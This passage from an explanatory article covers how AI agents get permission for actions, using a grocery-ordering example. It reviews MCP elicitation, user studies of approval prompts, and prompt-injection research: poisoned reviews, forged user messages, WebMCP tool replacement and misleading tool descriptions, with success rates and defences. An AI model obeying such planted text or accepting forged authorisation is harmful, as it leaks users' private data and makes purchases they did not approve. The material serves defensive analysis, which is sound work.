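          "message": "Place this order for £39.70, including £1.50 delivery?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "substitutes": {
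                "type": "boolean",
                "title": "Accept substitutes for missing items",
                "default": false
              }
            },
            "required": ["substitutes"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.Qk3xT9"
  }
}
```

That ends the first request. The client turns the schema into a small form and shows it to the user. If the user agrees, the client repeats the original call with the answer attached (both examples leave out the `_meta` block):

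```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 9,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "check_out",
    "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_a1b2c3" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_order": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "substitutes": false }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "v1.Qk3xT9"
  }
}
```

The user can accept, decline by pressing something like "No", or cancel by closing the form without choosing. The supermarket might offer a cheaper delivery slot if the user declines, or ask again later if the user cancels.

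Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires the client to show which server is requesting information, offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and let the user edit the answers before sending them. A server must not use a form to request passwords or payment credentials. It must use URL mode for those, in which the client displays the web domain, gets the user's consent and opens the server's page in a browser. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the payment may still fail or the user may leave before finishing.

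A client has to declare support for URL mode. The client in the earlier `add_items` example declared `"elicitation": {}`, which covers forms only, so the supermarket couldn't use elicitation to send that user to a payment page.

The `requestState` string, which the client must return unchanged, lets the server recognise the order without keeping a record of the first request. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) tells servers to assume an attacker may have altered the string. It recommends tying the string to the user and the original request, with a short expiry time. These measures don't stop someone from using the string twice, so a server that takes payments has to prevent that itself.

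The checkout tool's only argument is the basket's ID, which stays the same if somebody adds an item while the approval form is open. The supermarket should therefore also record the approved total or contents, and ask for approval again if they have changed.

Under the Model Context Protocol's July rules, a server may ask the user a question, which the protocol calls elicitation, only while it is handling a request from the client, so a form can't appear when the assistant is idle. Supabase, a database company quoted in the protocol's release announcement, plans to use elicitation to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data.

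Elicitation works only if the server requests it. A dishonest shop can take the order without asking the user, and even an honest one doesn't know about the £40 limit, so the host still needs its own check.

### Panels inside the conversation

Twelve groceries are hard to review in a form with a few plain fields. MCP Apps, an optional extension to the protocol, lets a tool show an interactive panel in the chat. The protocol's maintainers released it in January 2026, with support in Claude, ChatGPT and two programming tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The supermarket could use a panel to show each product with its picture, quantity and a "Remove" button. A user who wouldn't read a list of tool arguments would find this much easier to check.

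The panel runs in a sandboxed frame, so it can't reach the surrounding page or steal cookies, according to the Model Context Protocol's documentation. But it can call tools on its own server, and hosts can require the user's approval for these calls but don't have to. Without that approval step, code in the panel could call `check_out` when the user presses "Pay" or something else. The supermarket's developers write both the panel and the server's labels, so a host that doesn't rely on the labels has no more reason to rely on the panel's buttons.

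### An experiment with three designs

These mechanisms determine who can ask and when, but not whether people without technical training make good decisions when asked. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August with 113 people in the United States, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and tidying up. It attempted 18 actions, of which the day's tasks required 11. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants used one of three designs:

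- Under per-action approval, they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Under model review, Claude Sonnet 5 had already examined each action. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Under user-written rules, they first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

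The table gives the average results for the participants in each group:

| Measure | Per-action approval | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach executed per person, out of 7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
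| Of these, approved by the user | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Of these, run without a prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan found that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three designs, so per-action approval didn't do better just because people refused everything.

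The rules reduced the number of prompts but saved little time. The 35 participants spent a total of 3,415 seconds answering prompts, or about 98 seconds each, which leaves roughly 31 of the 129 seconds for setting up the rules. Over weeks of use, this one-time setup would matter less.

### Why the rules stopped so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for every category. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, even though it feels cautious, and many participants said yes when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under the rules.

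The clearest case is private information, where both actions were overreach and choosing "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten participants chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Those 23 then gave 17 approvals for reading the user's private messages and 15 for reading bank transactions.

Participants using the rules also approved a larger share of the overreach actions they saw (67%, compared with 40% under per-action approval and 46% under model review). If they had approved only 40%, the rules would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, almost the same as per-action approval. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from how participants answered the prompts, not from the rules that ran automatically.

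The experiment can't show why this happened. People who had set up rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison of prompts is also slightly uneven, because anyone who chose "never" no longer saw the actions they most wanted to refuse. That can't account for the whole gap, because 60% of overreach went ahead even after counting everything the "never" rules blocked.

Some of the overreach was also fairly harmless. All 31 participants in the rules group who saw the request to call the airport approved it, as did most people in the other groups. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% for per-action approval, 40% for model review and 61% for the rules, but the pattern remains.

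The model reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, and the users then allowed nearly half of them. A host that blocked everything the reviewer flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three required actions, including the airport ride the user had asked for. How well model review protects people therefore depends heavily on what happens after the model flags an action.

The study was limited to a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes, with no real money or private messages at stake and nobody attacking the assistant. The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people made decisions and which actions they saw, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment ended, but the first 94 participants showed the same pattern with slightly larger gaps.

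To apply these categories, the host also has to classify each tool correctly, for example by labeling `check_out` as a tool that spends money. Yan built a program that sits between the client and the server and uses a model to classify tools from their names, descriptions and schemas. In a simulation with "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% that it should have left alone. Its labels for ten clear tools were the same in every run, but its action labels varied for five of ten difficult ones. The experiment with people used fixed labels, so these errors didn't affect its results.

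### Permission that depends on the arguments

"Spend money" is a very broad category, and so is "Always Allow" for a whole tool. ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues introduced in May, gives permission for a limited range of calls. It sits between the host and the servers and handles each call in four steps:

1. A language model describes the call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting.
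2. A conventional program checks the description against the rules the user has written. It blocks any call that breaks one, even if the user has approved similar calls.
3. If an earlier approval covers the call, the program lets it run.
4. Otherwise, ConLeash asks the user and offers permissions of different breadths, such as this file, this folder or the whole project.

An approval covers a call only if it is at least as broad as the call in source, destination, sensitivity and set of effects. In the paper's notation, a call is φ = ⟨lᵢ, lₒ, τ, E⟩, with the four elements in that order. An approval φ′ covers φ when lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′, where ⊑ means "is no broader than".

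For example, a user might let the assistant search a folder of sales documents. With an ordinary "Always Allow", the same tool could later search the user's whole home folder without a prompt. ConLeash would detect that the new search covers a larger folder and prompt the user again. It also tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so a private file is still treated as sensitive if the assistant compresses it before emailing it.

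Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls for 13 real MCP servers. In 203 of them, every call stayed within the user's approval. In the others, at least one call exceeded the approval or broke a rule. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. It got every step right in 96% of the single-server sequences, but in only 83% of those with several servers. The grocery order uses two servers, so the 83% figure is more relevant to it.

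A language model generated the test sequences, and the researchers derived the correct answers by simulating the same approval process that ConLeash uses. The test therefore shows that ConLeash can apply its own definition of a boundary, not that it stops the actions users would object to. The often-quoted delay of 8.2 milliseconds covers only the final check. The language model's part took 4.69 seconds per call, though storing its answers in advance could avoid much of that delay.

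A second test used 50 real work sessions from six software developers at two companies. The sessions contained 291 calls that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and granting a tool permanent permission caught none. Auto mode was unlikely to do well on this test because it judges whether an action is dangerous in itself and doesn't track what the user approved earlier. Li and colleagues left malicious servers out of ConLeash's threat model.

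None of the four properties records an amount of money, which is the most important thing to know when buying groceries. Adding flour to the basket and paying for it could both count as writing to an outside service, so a user who approved basket changes too broadly might also approve the checkout without meaning to.

### Why liking a design doesn't show that it protects

Li and colleagues also had the 16 people try ConLeash and ordinary permission buttons on six tasks, four of which contained calls that went too far. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. All 16 said they would trust ConLeash if it disagreed with a model reviewer. They chose "Always Allow" for 46% of decisions with ConLeash and 13% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash's permissions were narrower, so choosing "Always Allow" more often doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

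This is good evidence that people found ConLeash pleasant to use. But the main comparison measures which buttons they pressed, not how many unwanted actions they stopped. A participant who unknowingly approves a harmful call can still be satisfied, because nothing on the screen reveals the mistake.

Yan's results show that users' sense of control can be a poor guide to how many overreach actions they stop. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, with no reliable differences, although those with rules let through about 50% more overreach actions than those who approved each step. The ConLeash participants may also differ from ordinary users, because the researchers recruited them through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 used AI agents every day.

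In another part of the study, participants wrote rules in their own words and then worked with a live agent. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48 rules. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", which is how someone without technical training might phrase a rule. A host could ask the user whether "touch" includes looking at the photos.

### Predicting what the user would choose

An assistant could learn from the user's earlier decisions instead of asking for rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 205 people imaginary situations and asked which personal data an assistant could share. Their system predicted each person's answers from that person's other choices and those of similar people.

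The predictor was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on the cases it was most confident about. Without any history for the person, its accuracy was 66.9%. Adding the person's decisions on just one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8%.

At 85% accuracy, about one decision in seven is wrong. That may be tolerable for suggesting whether to share a delivery address, but not for deciding whether to pay. The study covered only data sharing, so it provides no evidence about purchases.

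A deeper problem with copying people's choices is that a system that predicts them accurately will also reproduce their mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access. People can also be inconsistent. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 24 of 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Predicting their preferences would mean guessing whether the earlier refusal or the later approval was the real one.

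### When each step looks fine

All of these designs judge one call at a time, but a series of acceptable calls can have an unacceptable result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The assistant copies the raw invoices into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

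Similarly, the model could copy a private paragraph from Priya's email into the grocery order's note for the delivery driver, and the final call would still be an ordinary checkout.

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per design. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
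|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last design, the prompt quoted the original instruction, named the exact action, and described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. Users could open the evidence for each claim.

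Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that organising the information reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, there were seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with the organised prompt and the same number with the log. Even with the best prompt, people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

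### The eight supermarket calls under each design

The grocery order uses eight different tools, two for mail and six for the supermarket. Assume that the user approves everything and that the server asks no questions of its own. The number of prompts then depends on the design:

| Design | First order | Next order | What happens at the checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 8 | 8 | The user decides, after seven other prompts |
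| "Always Allow" for every tool | 8 | 0 | From the second order on, the assistant pays without asking |
| "Always Allow" for every tool except checkout | 8 | 1 | The user decides |
| Model review | Probably 1 | Probably 1 | The reviewer decides whether to ask |
| Yan's categories, all set to "ask" | 3 | 3 | The user decides, after two prompts about mail |
| The same categories, with private information set to "allow" | 1 | 1 | The user decides |
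| Permission tied to arguments | About 4 | 1 or more | The user decides, if the earlier approvals don't cover paying |

The figure for model review assumes that the reviewer asks the user to approve the purchase, as it did with the airport ride in Yan's study, even though the task required that ride. The figure for permission tied to arguments assumes separate approvals for reading Priya's messages, searching the supermarket, changing the basket and paying. If someone else sends the next recipe, the assistant has to ask for permission to read that person's messages.

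For this order, it makes sense for the assistant to run the first seven calls without interruption and ask for approval once, at the checkout. The user requested those steps and can easily empty the basket or release the delivery slot. The assistant doesn't need to send or delete mail, so "never" is a better rule than "ask" for both actions.

The evidence for reducing prompts is weaker than it may seem. In Yan's experiment, the people who answered all 18 prompts blocked the most overreach. Consent fatigue probably takes longer than 11 minutes to develop, but none of these studies followed people through months of weekly shopping. The stronger reason for a single prompt at checkout is that the host can design that prompt well.

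A prompt that simply shows the tool and its inputs might look like this:

> Supermarket wants to use **check_out**
>
> basket_id: bsk_a1b2c3
>
> [Allow once] [Always allow] [Deny]

This follows the specification's advice to show users the inputs before sending a call, but it is useless to the person reading it. They can't see what is in the basket or what it costs, and one of the buttons would let the assistant pay for any future basket. A better prompt applies what Hossain and colleagues recommend:

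> **Place this supermarket order for £39.70?**
>
> You asked for: the ingredients for Priya's recipe, for under £40
>
> 12 items, £38.20 [See all]
>
> Delivery on Saturday, 18:00 to 19:00, £1.50
>
> Changed from the recipe: margarine instead of butter, which is out of stock
>
> Note to the driver: none
>
> [Pay £39.70] [Change something] [Don't order]

The price, items and delivery time should come from the supermarket's server, because a summary written by the model could repeat the model's mistake. The call contains only the basket's ID, so the host has to read the basket again before filling in the prompt. The line about margarine matters most, since it shows a decision the user didn't make. If the assistant had added vanilla extract, that should appear there too.

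If the supermarket's server also asks for confirmation through elicitation, the user will see two questions about one payment. The host should keep its own prompt for a server it doesn't trust. For a reviewed supermarket connector, the host could show the server's question in the same window, next to the user's original request. If the total changes after the user presses "Pay £39.70", the approval no longer applies and the assistant has to ask again.

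## Keeping hostile content from steering the agent

The checkout prompt appears after seven other calls. By then the assistant has read an email, a list of products and perhaps some reviews, and any of that text may already have changed the order. A user who sees 12 plausible items for £38.20 may not notice that one was added because of something a stranger wrote. The assistant's maker therefore has to keep hostile text from steering the agent before checkout, and to limit what the agent can do if that fails.

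### Why the model can't reliably separate instructions from data

A supermarket's website stores product reviews in a database and displays them as text. Properly written software keeps commands and data apart, so it never runs a review as a command, whatever the customer typed.

A language model has no such separation, because it receives Priya's email in the same sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) as the user's request. The host can label where the email starts and ends, but those labels are tokens too. Google (2026) therefore tells developers of browser agents that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the user than the email, but it can't ensure that the model always does.

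Many tasks also require the assistant to follow instructions in what it reads, such as a recipe. If Priya's email says the cake needs unsalted butter, the assistant should buy some, but it shouldn't buy a £30 gift card because the same email asks for one. A model that ignored every instruction in an email would resist this attack, but it couldn't shop from a recipe. Since neither request comes from the user, the assistant has to work out which one belongs to the task.

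### How one line could redirect an order

A hostile line could reach the assistant in Priya's email if someone had taken over her account, or in a stranger's message that matched the same search. On the supermarket's website, anyone who can post a review can put text in front of the agent. An attacker could write that only an expensive brand is suitable, claim that the shop has moved to another address, or give a new delivery address as if the user had already agreed to it. Attackers can also make the text invisible to people but readable to the agent (Fortune, 2025).

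In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on four browser agents, including OpenAI's Operator. The attacker could only place content on pages, such as comments or adverts. The planted text was written to look like help with the agent's task, such as a notice that the page was out of date, rather than an instruction to drop the task. The attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time in causing harmful actions, which included leaking passwords and reading files on the user's computer. The agents and models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The technique is still relevant because real websites also contain helpful notices, and the agent should follow some of them.

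WebMCP adds places where hostile text can enter. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) lists a tool's description and the result the tool returns. It also warns about what the agent sends to the site. For example, if the supermarket used its own AI to read delivery notes, a misled assistant could pass hostile text to that AI.

Hostile content can do much more harm than making an agent buy the wrong flour when the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. An attacker can then use the text to tell the model which data to take and where to send it. In the grocery order, the mailbox contains the private data, and the emails and reviews are the untrusted text. The agent can leak private text through an email, a product search or a note to the driver. Even opening a web page can leak data, because the address can contain private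 text and the browser sends the address to the site's operator.

Taking away any one of the three stops this kind of theft. If the user copies Priya's recipe into the chat instead of connecting the mailbox, the model can access little worth stealing. But a hostile review could still get the model to put the wrong things in the basket, because that requires no private data.

### Fixed rules in the browser

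Google has published advice for developers of browser agents and an account of how it protects Gemini in Chrome. The advice divides defences into fixed rules, which give the same result every time, and model judgements, which are sometimes wrong. Hostile text can't change a rule in the browser's code, though it may affect a model's judgement.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Chrome keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. For the grocery order, the agent might read a recipe site and fill the basket at the supermarket. If a review pointed it to another shop, the browser would block the visit unless that shop passed a relevance check. Chrome also hides any frame that comes from an unrelated site, so a hostile advert in that frame never reaches the model. The design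 limits web addresses generated by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to leak private text in an address.

These limits can interrupt a legitimate task. If Priya's recipe links to a specialist baking shop, the agent may have to stop. They also don't help when the hostile text is on a permitted site, such as in a supermarket's reviews, which are normally part of its own pages. The limits aren't entirely fixed, because although the browser enforces the lists, a variant of Chrome's model-based checker decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. Chrome's first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

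Limits on input length are easier to enforce. Google advises agents to reject any tool response above a set size, which stops an attacker from burying an instruction in pages of filler or overloading the model's input. Google (2026) also advises websites to aim for no more than 500 characters in a tool's description and 1,500 in a result. A long recipe could exceed the target for results, so the agent might have to fetch it in parts. The main weakness of length limits is that a hostile instruction can be short enough to fit within them.

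User confirmation can also be a fixed rule if the trigger is fixed. Chrome uses a list to identify certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens them. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause", because the system must first recognise that a click is, for example, a purchase. Confirmation can stop hostile text from causing a payment without the user's knowledge. However, it takes time and attention, and it fails when people approve without noticing the problem, as they often did in the experiments on approval prompts.

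### Defences that rely on a model

A host can use a technique called spotlighting to mark untrusted text as data for the model. The simplest way is to put special tags around Priya's email. An attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the email, making the text after it seem to come from outside the email. The host can prevent this by converting the email to Base64, a code that represents text with letters, digits and a few symbols, but this takes about a third more tokens. The model also still has to decode the email to find the ingredients, and encoding doesn't make a lie in the email less convincing.

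On a WebMCP page, the site's developers can add `untrustedContentHint` to a tool that returns other people's text, such as reviews. Developers may forget to add it, and dishonest ones will leave it out. Google lists heeding the hint among the fixed rules, but this depends on the model following an instruction about the hint, so it still relies on the model's judgement.

Companies also train models to resist injection, which can have side effects. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist these attacks. In one test, the user had asked only for a summary of some emails, so the assistant shouldn't have sent anything. The ordinary model sent a reply in about half the cases, and SecAlign in more than 85%. In another test, neither model obeyed the planted instructions, but SecAlign reported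 only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. These results cover one training method on one older model, but they show that resisting familiar attacks is a different skill from understanding what the user has allowed.

A classifier is a model that scans text for signs of an attack. Chrome's classifier checks every page while the main model is planning, and it blocks actions based on text it flags as aimed at the agent. Google advises other developers to scan tool descriptions and results too, and to return an error if the classifier finds an injection. This can stop attacks with familiar wording before the agent acts on them, but a false alarm over one odd but innocent review could make a product page unusable.

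Classifiers do badly when the attack has no suspicious wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the user or an organisation's policy had authorised the assistant to act, and the other made a neutral request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test put them at a disadvantage because they check for typical attack phrases and weren't given the user's request. It didn't include Chrome's classifier, but any classifier given only the email has the same problem, because a false claim can be worded identically to a true one.

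Chrome's most distinctive defence is the User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action after the main model has planned it. The critic receives the user's goal and a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text in a hostile review can't reach it directly. If the main model tries to buy a gift card during the grocery order, the critic can veto the purchase and send back feedback. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

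The critic has less information than the main model, which protects it but also limits how well it can judge actions. It can't tell whether Priya asked for almond flour or a review led the agent to it, and buying almond flour for a cake looks reasonable. It could also reject an unusual action that the recipe requires. Hostile text may still reach the critic indirectly, since the misled model chooses the details of the action that the critic checks. Running another model on every action also requires more computing power.

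Google recommends using such a critic to check for unnecessary personal data as well. An agent can share such data even when no text instructs it to. Huang describes a clothes shop whose search tool requests the customer's age, location and whether she is pregnant, along with her size. An assistant that has these details from earlier conversations might fill them in to be helpful. A critic could flag the details that a dress search doesn't need, but it would have to judge which those are.

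### When a page's tools change during the task

Most websites load scripts from other companies for purposes such as adverts and analytics. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) examines what happens if an attacker takes control of one of these scripts. On a page with WebMCP tools, the script can remove a tool, register a false one under the same name, or add a new tool with a misleading description.

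The study tested three models on four tasks: saving an article from a search, emailing a sales report, buying the contents of a shopping basket and updating a graphics driver. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server:

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average | Tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
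| Remove the real tool and replace it | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register a false tool before the real one | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Hide the misleading part in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| Combine a misleading description with another trick | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

Attacks that replaced a tool nearly always succeeded, but they usually broke the task. A user whose checkout fails will at least know that something went wrong. Attacks that used misleading descriptions succeeded less often, but more than 80% of the tasks still finished. For example, a false tool might be described as a required step before checkout, collect the details of a grocery order and then let the real checkout continue. The groceries would still arrive, so the user would have no reason to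 suspect anything.

The low completion rates for replaced tools are less reassuring than they look because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the rates result from how the researchers wrote the false tools. An attacker who knew what the real checkout returned could send back a convincing success message, and the agent would probably carry on.

A length limit would have stopped the long description, which had 1,203 words, far above Google's recommended 500 characters. But the short description was more effective on average.

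Labels gave mixed results. In a follow-up test, marking a suspicious tool as read-only led the models to call it in 87% of runs on average. Another tool with only that label succeeded in 6% of runs in the wider comparison. A tool with a neutral name and description never succeeded. The two labelled tools had different names, and the individual results in the follow-up were all multiples of 20%, which suggests that each model had only a few runs. The label may well make an agent less careful, but how much is uncertain.

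Even without an agent, a hostile script on a page can read what the user types, change the basket and copy card details from a form. The main new danger is that the agent has information the page doesn't. A script on the supermarket's site can't open Priya's email, but a false tool could request the text of the recipe message from the agent, along with anything else from the conversation. The study is therefore better evidence of a risk to the user's other data than of a new way to steal a supermarket order.

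The three models discussed here are also no longer the latest. Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Better models should help against misleading descriptions, since the attack's average success with the short description fell from 74% on two older models to 59% on the three discussed here. They probably can't do much about a replaced tool, because the model is given only the false one and has nothing to compare it with.

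The browser has to prevent that attack. Lee and colleagues tried two defences outside the model. One tied each tool's name to the source that registered it and rejected that name from any other source. The other restricted the information that third-party tools could receive. Together, the defences reduced the success rate of all five attacks to 0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as they did without them. The agents still called the intended tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

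These defences are promising but not ready for users to rely on. The study simulated both WebMCP and the checks instead of using Chrome's own implementation, and no attacker tried to get around them. Browsers also normally give another company's script on the supermarket's page the same rights as the supermarket's own code, so Chrome's limits on sites wouldn't stop it. The browser would need another way to know who had registered each tool.

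### What the laboratories' attack rates mean

AI companies now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their models. The figures are useful, but they come from different tests:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | 2.6% |
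| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's tests of hidden instructions, average | 2.94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | The same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 3.77% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* and the GPT figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Only the 0% rate is specific to browsers. OpenAI's percentages are averages over its test environments, while Gray Swan, a security company, gave the attacker 15 attempts. The table therefore can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna is safer in a browser.

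Both companies have released newer models since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external injection test. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* describes GPT-6 Astra as more robust than Sol, which had been well behind Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Google attacks Chrome's agent with automatically generated malicious websites and measures how often the attacks succeed, but Parker's account doesn't give the rate, so it can't be used to compare Gemini in Chrome with the other two companies' agents.

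Even with a score of 0% across the 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of attacks could still succeed, at 95% confidence, if the scenarios were a random sample. This limit would apply only to attacks similar to those in the test.

The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Sol's rate of 3.77%, an attacker would have about a 32% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and about a 98% chance in a hundred.

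Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single attempt against that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. It reported measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some situations and failed every time in others. The formula therefore overestimates how often simple repetition succeeds, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

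The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. Readers can therefore infer very little from a coding rate about the risk of grocery shopping in a browser, where, as Anthropic points out, the agent meets text from many sources and can take many kinds of action.

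A low attack success rate may be acceptable for one user, because a stranger is unlikely to send them a hundred tailored emails about cake. But if 100,000 agents read a hostile review and it misled one in a thousand, about 100 of the supermarket's orders would go wrong. The attacker could also test different wordings privately on the same model before posting the best one.

### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

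In December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers were probably here to stay. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made a more precise argument for this view in May 2026. They think the usual description of prompt injection, as instructions hidden in data, doesn't cover the harder cases. They would instead judge whether an action is appropriate in its context, which depends on who is asking, who will receive the result, whose information is concerned, what kind of action or information is involved and who authorised it.

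An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, Priya's email might say that the user has agreed to have the groceries delivered to her flat. The assistant should use her address if this is true, but not if an attacker wrote it. The email may be identical in both cases, so an assistant with no other information has to treat them the same way.

Formally, if the agent uses Priya's address with probability p, it does so in both cases. The attack then succeeds with probability p, and the agent wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. A smarter model would have the same problem, because its input doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

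The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attack an email assistant that ran on the same model. The user had asked only for tasks such as summaries, but the assistant also had a tool for sending email. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker could try up to three series of 15 emails, revising them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, including GPT-5.4 (63.3% of the time) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

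These models are older than Opus 5, and the attacker had an unusual advantage because it could read the assistant's instructions. But a model that scores well on current injection tests can still accept a false claim of permission. Anthropic's September system card reports that Mythos 5.1 resists injection well but accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

The reply to the argument is that the agent doesn't have to be impossible to fool, as long as limits outside the model restrict what a fooled agent can do. With Lee and colleagues' defences, for example, agents still called the tools but the data stayed inside. The email experiment also supports the reply. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant sent an email, and the user hadn't asked it to send any, so a host that withheld the sending tool for that task would have stopped every successful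 attack, however persuasive the forged messages were.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't dispute that such measures help. Their proof applies only where a true and a false claim look the same after every available check, and they acknowledge that it can't show how often this happens. The assistant can get information the attacker doesn't control by asking the user whether the groceries should really go to Priya's flat, but this interrupts the user and relies somewhat on their attention.

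Clear instructions can also help. In another of their tests, which had no attacker, a colleague's email combined a permitted internal task with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 sent the outside message in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that such messages needed approval. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%, so stating a boundary doesn't replace a limit that the host enforces.

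Outside limits do well on the grocery order, but each leaves something open:

| What hostile text might try | Limit outside the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forward private mail to a stranger | The mail connector has no permission to send | Private text leaves in a product search or a note to the driver |
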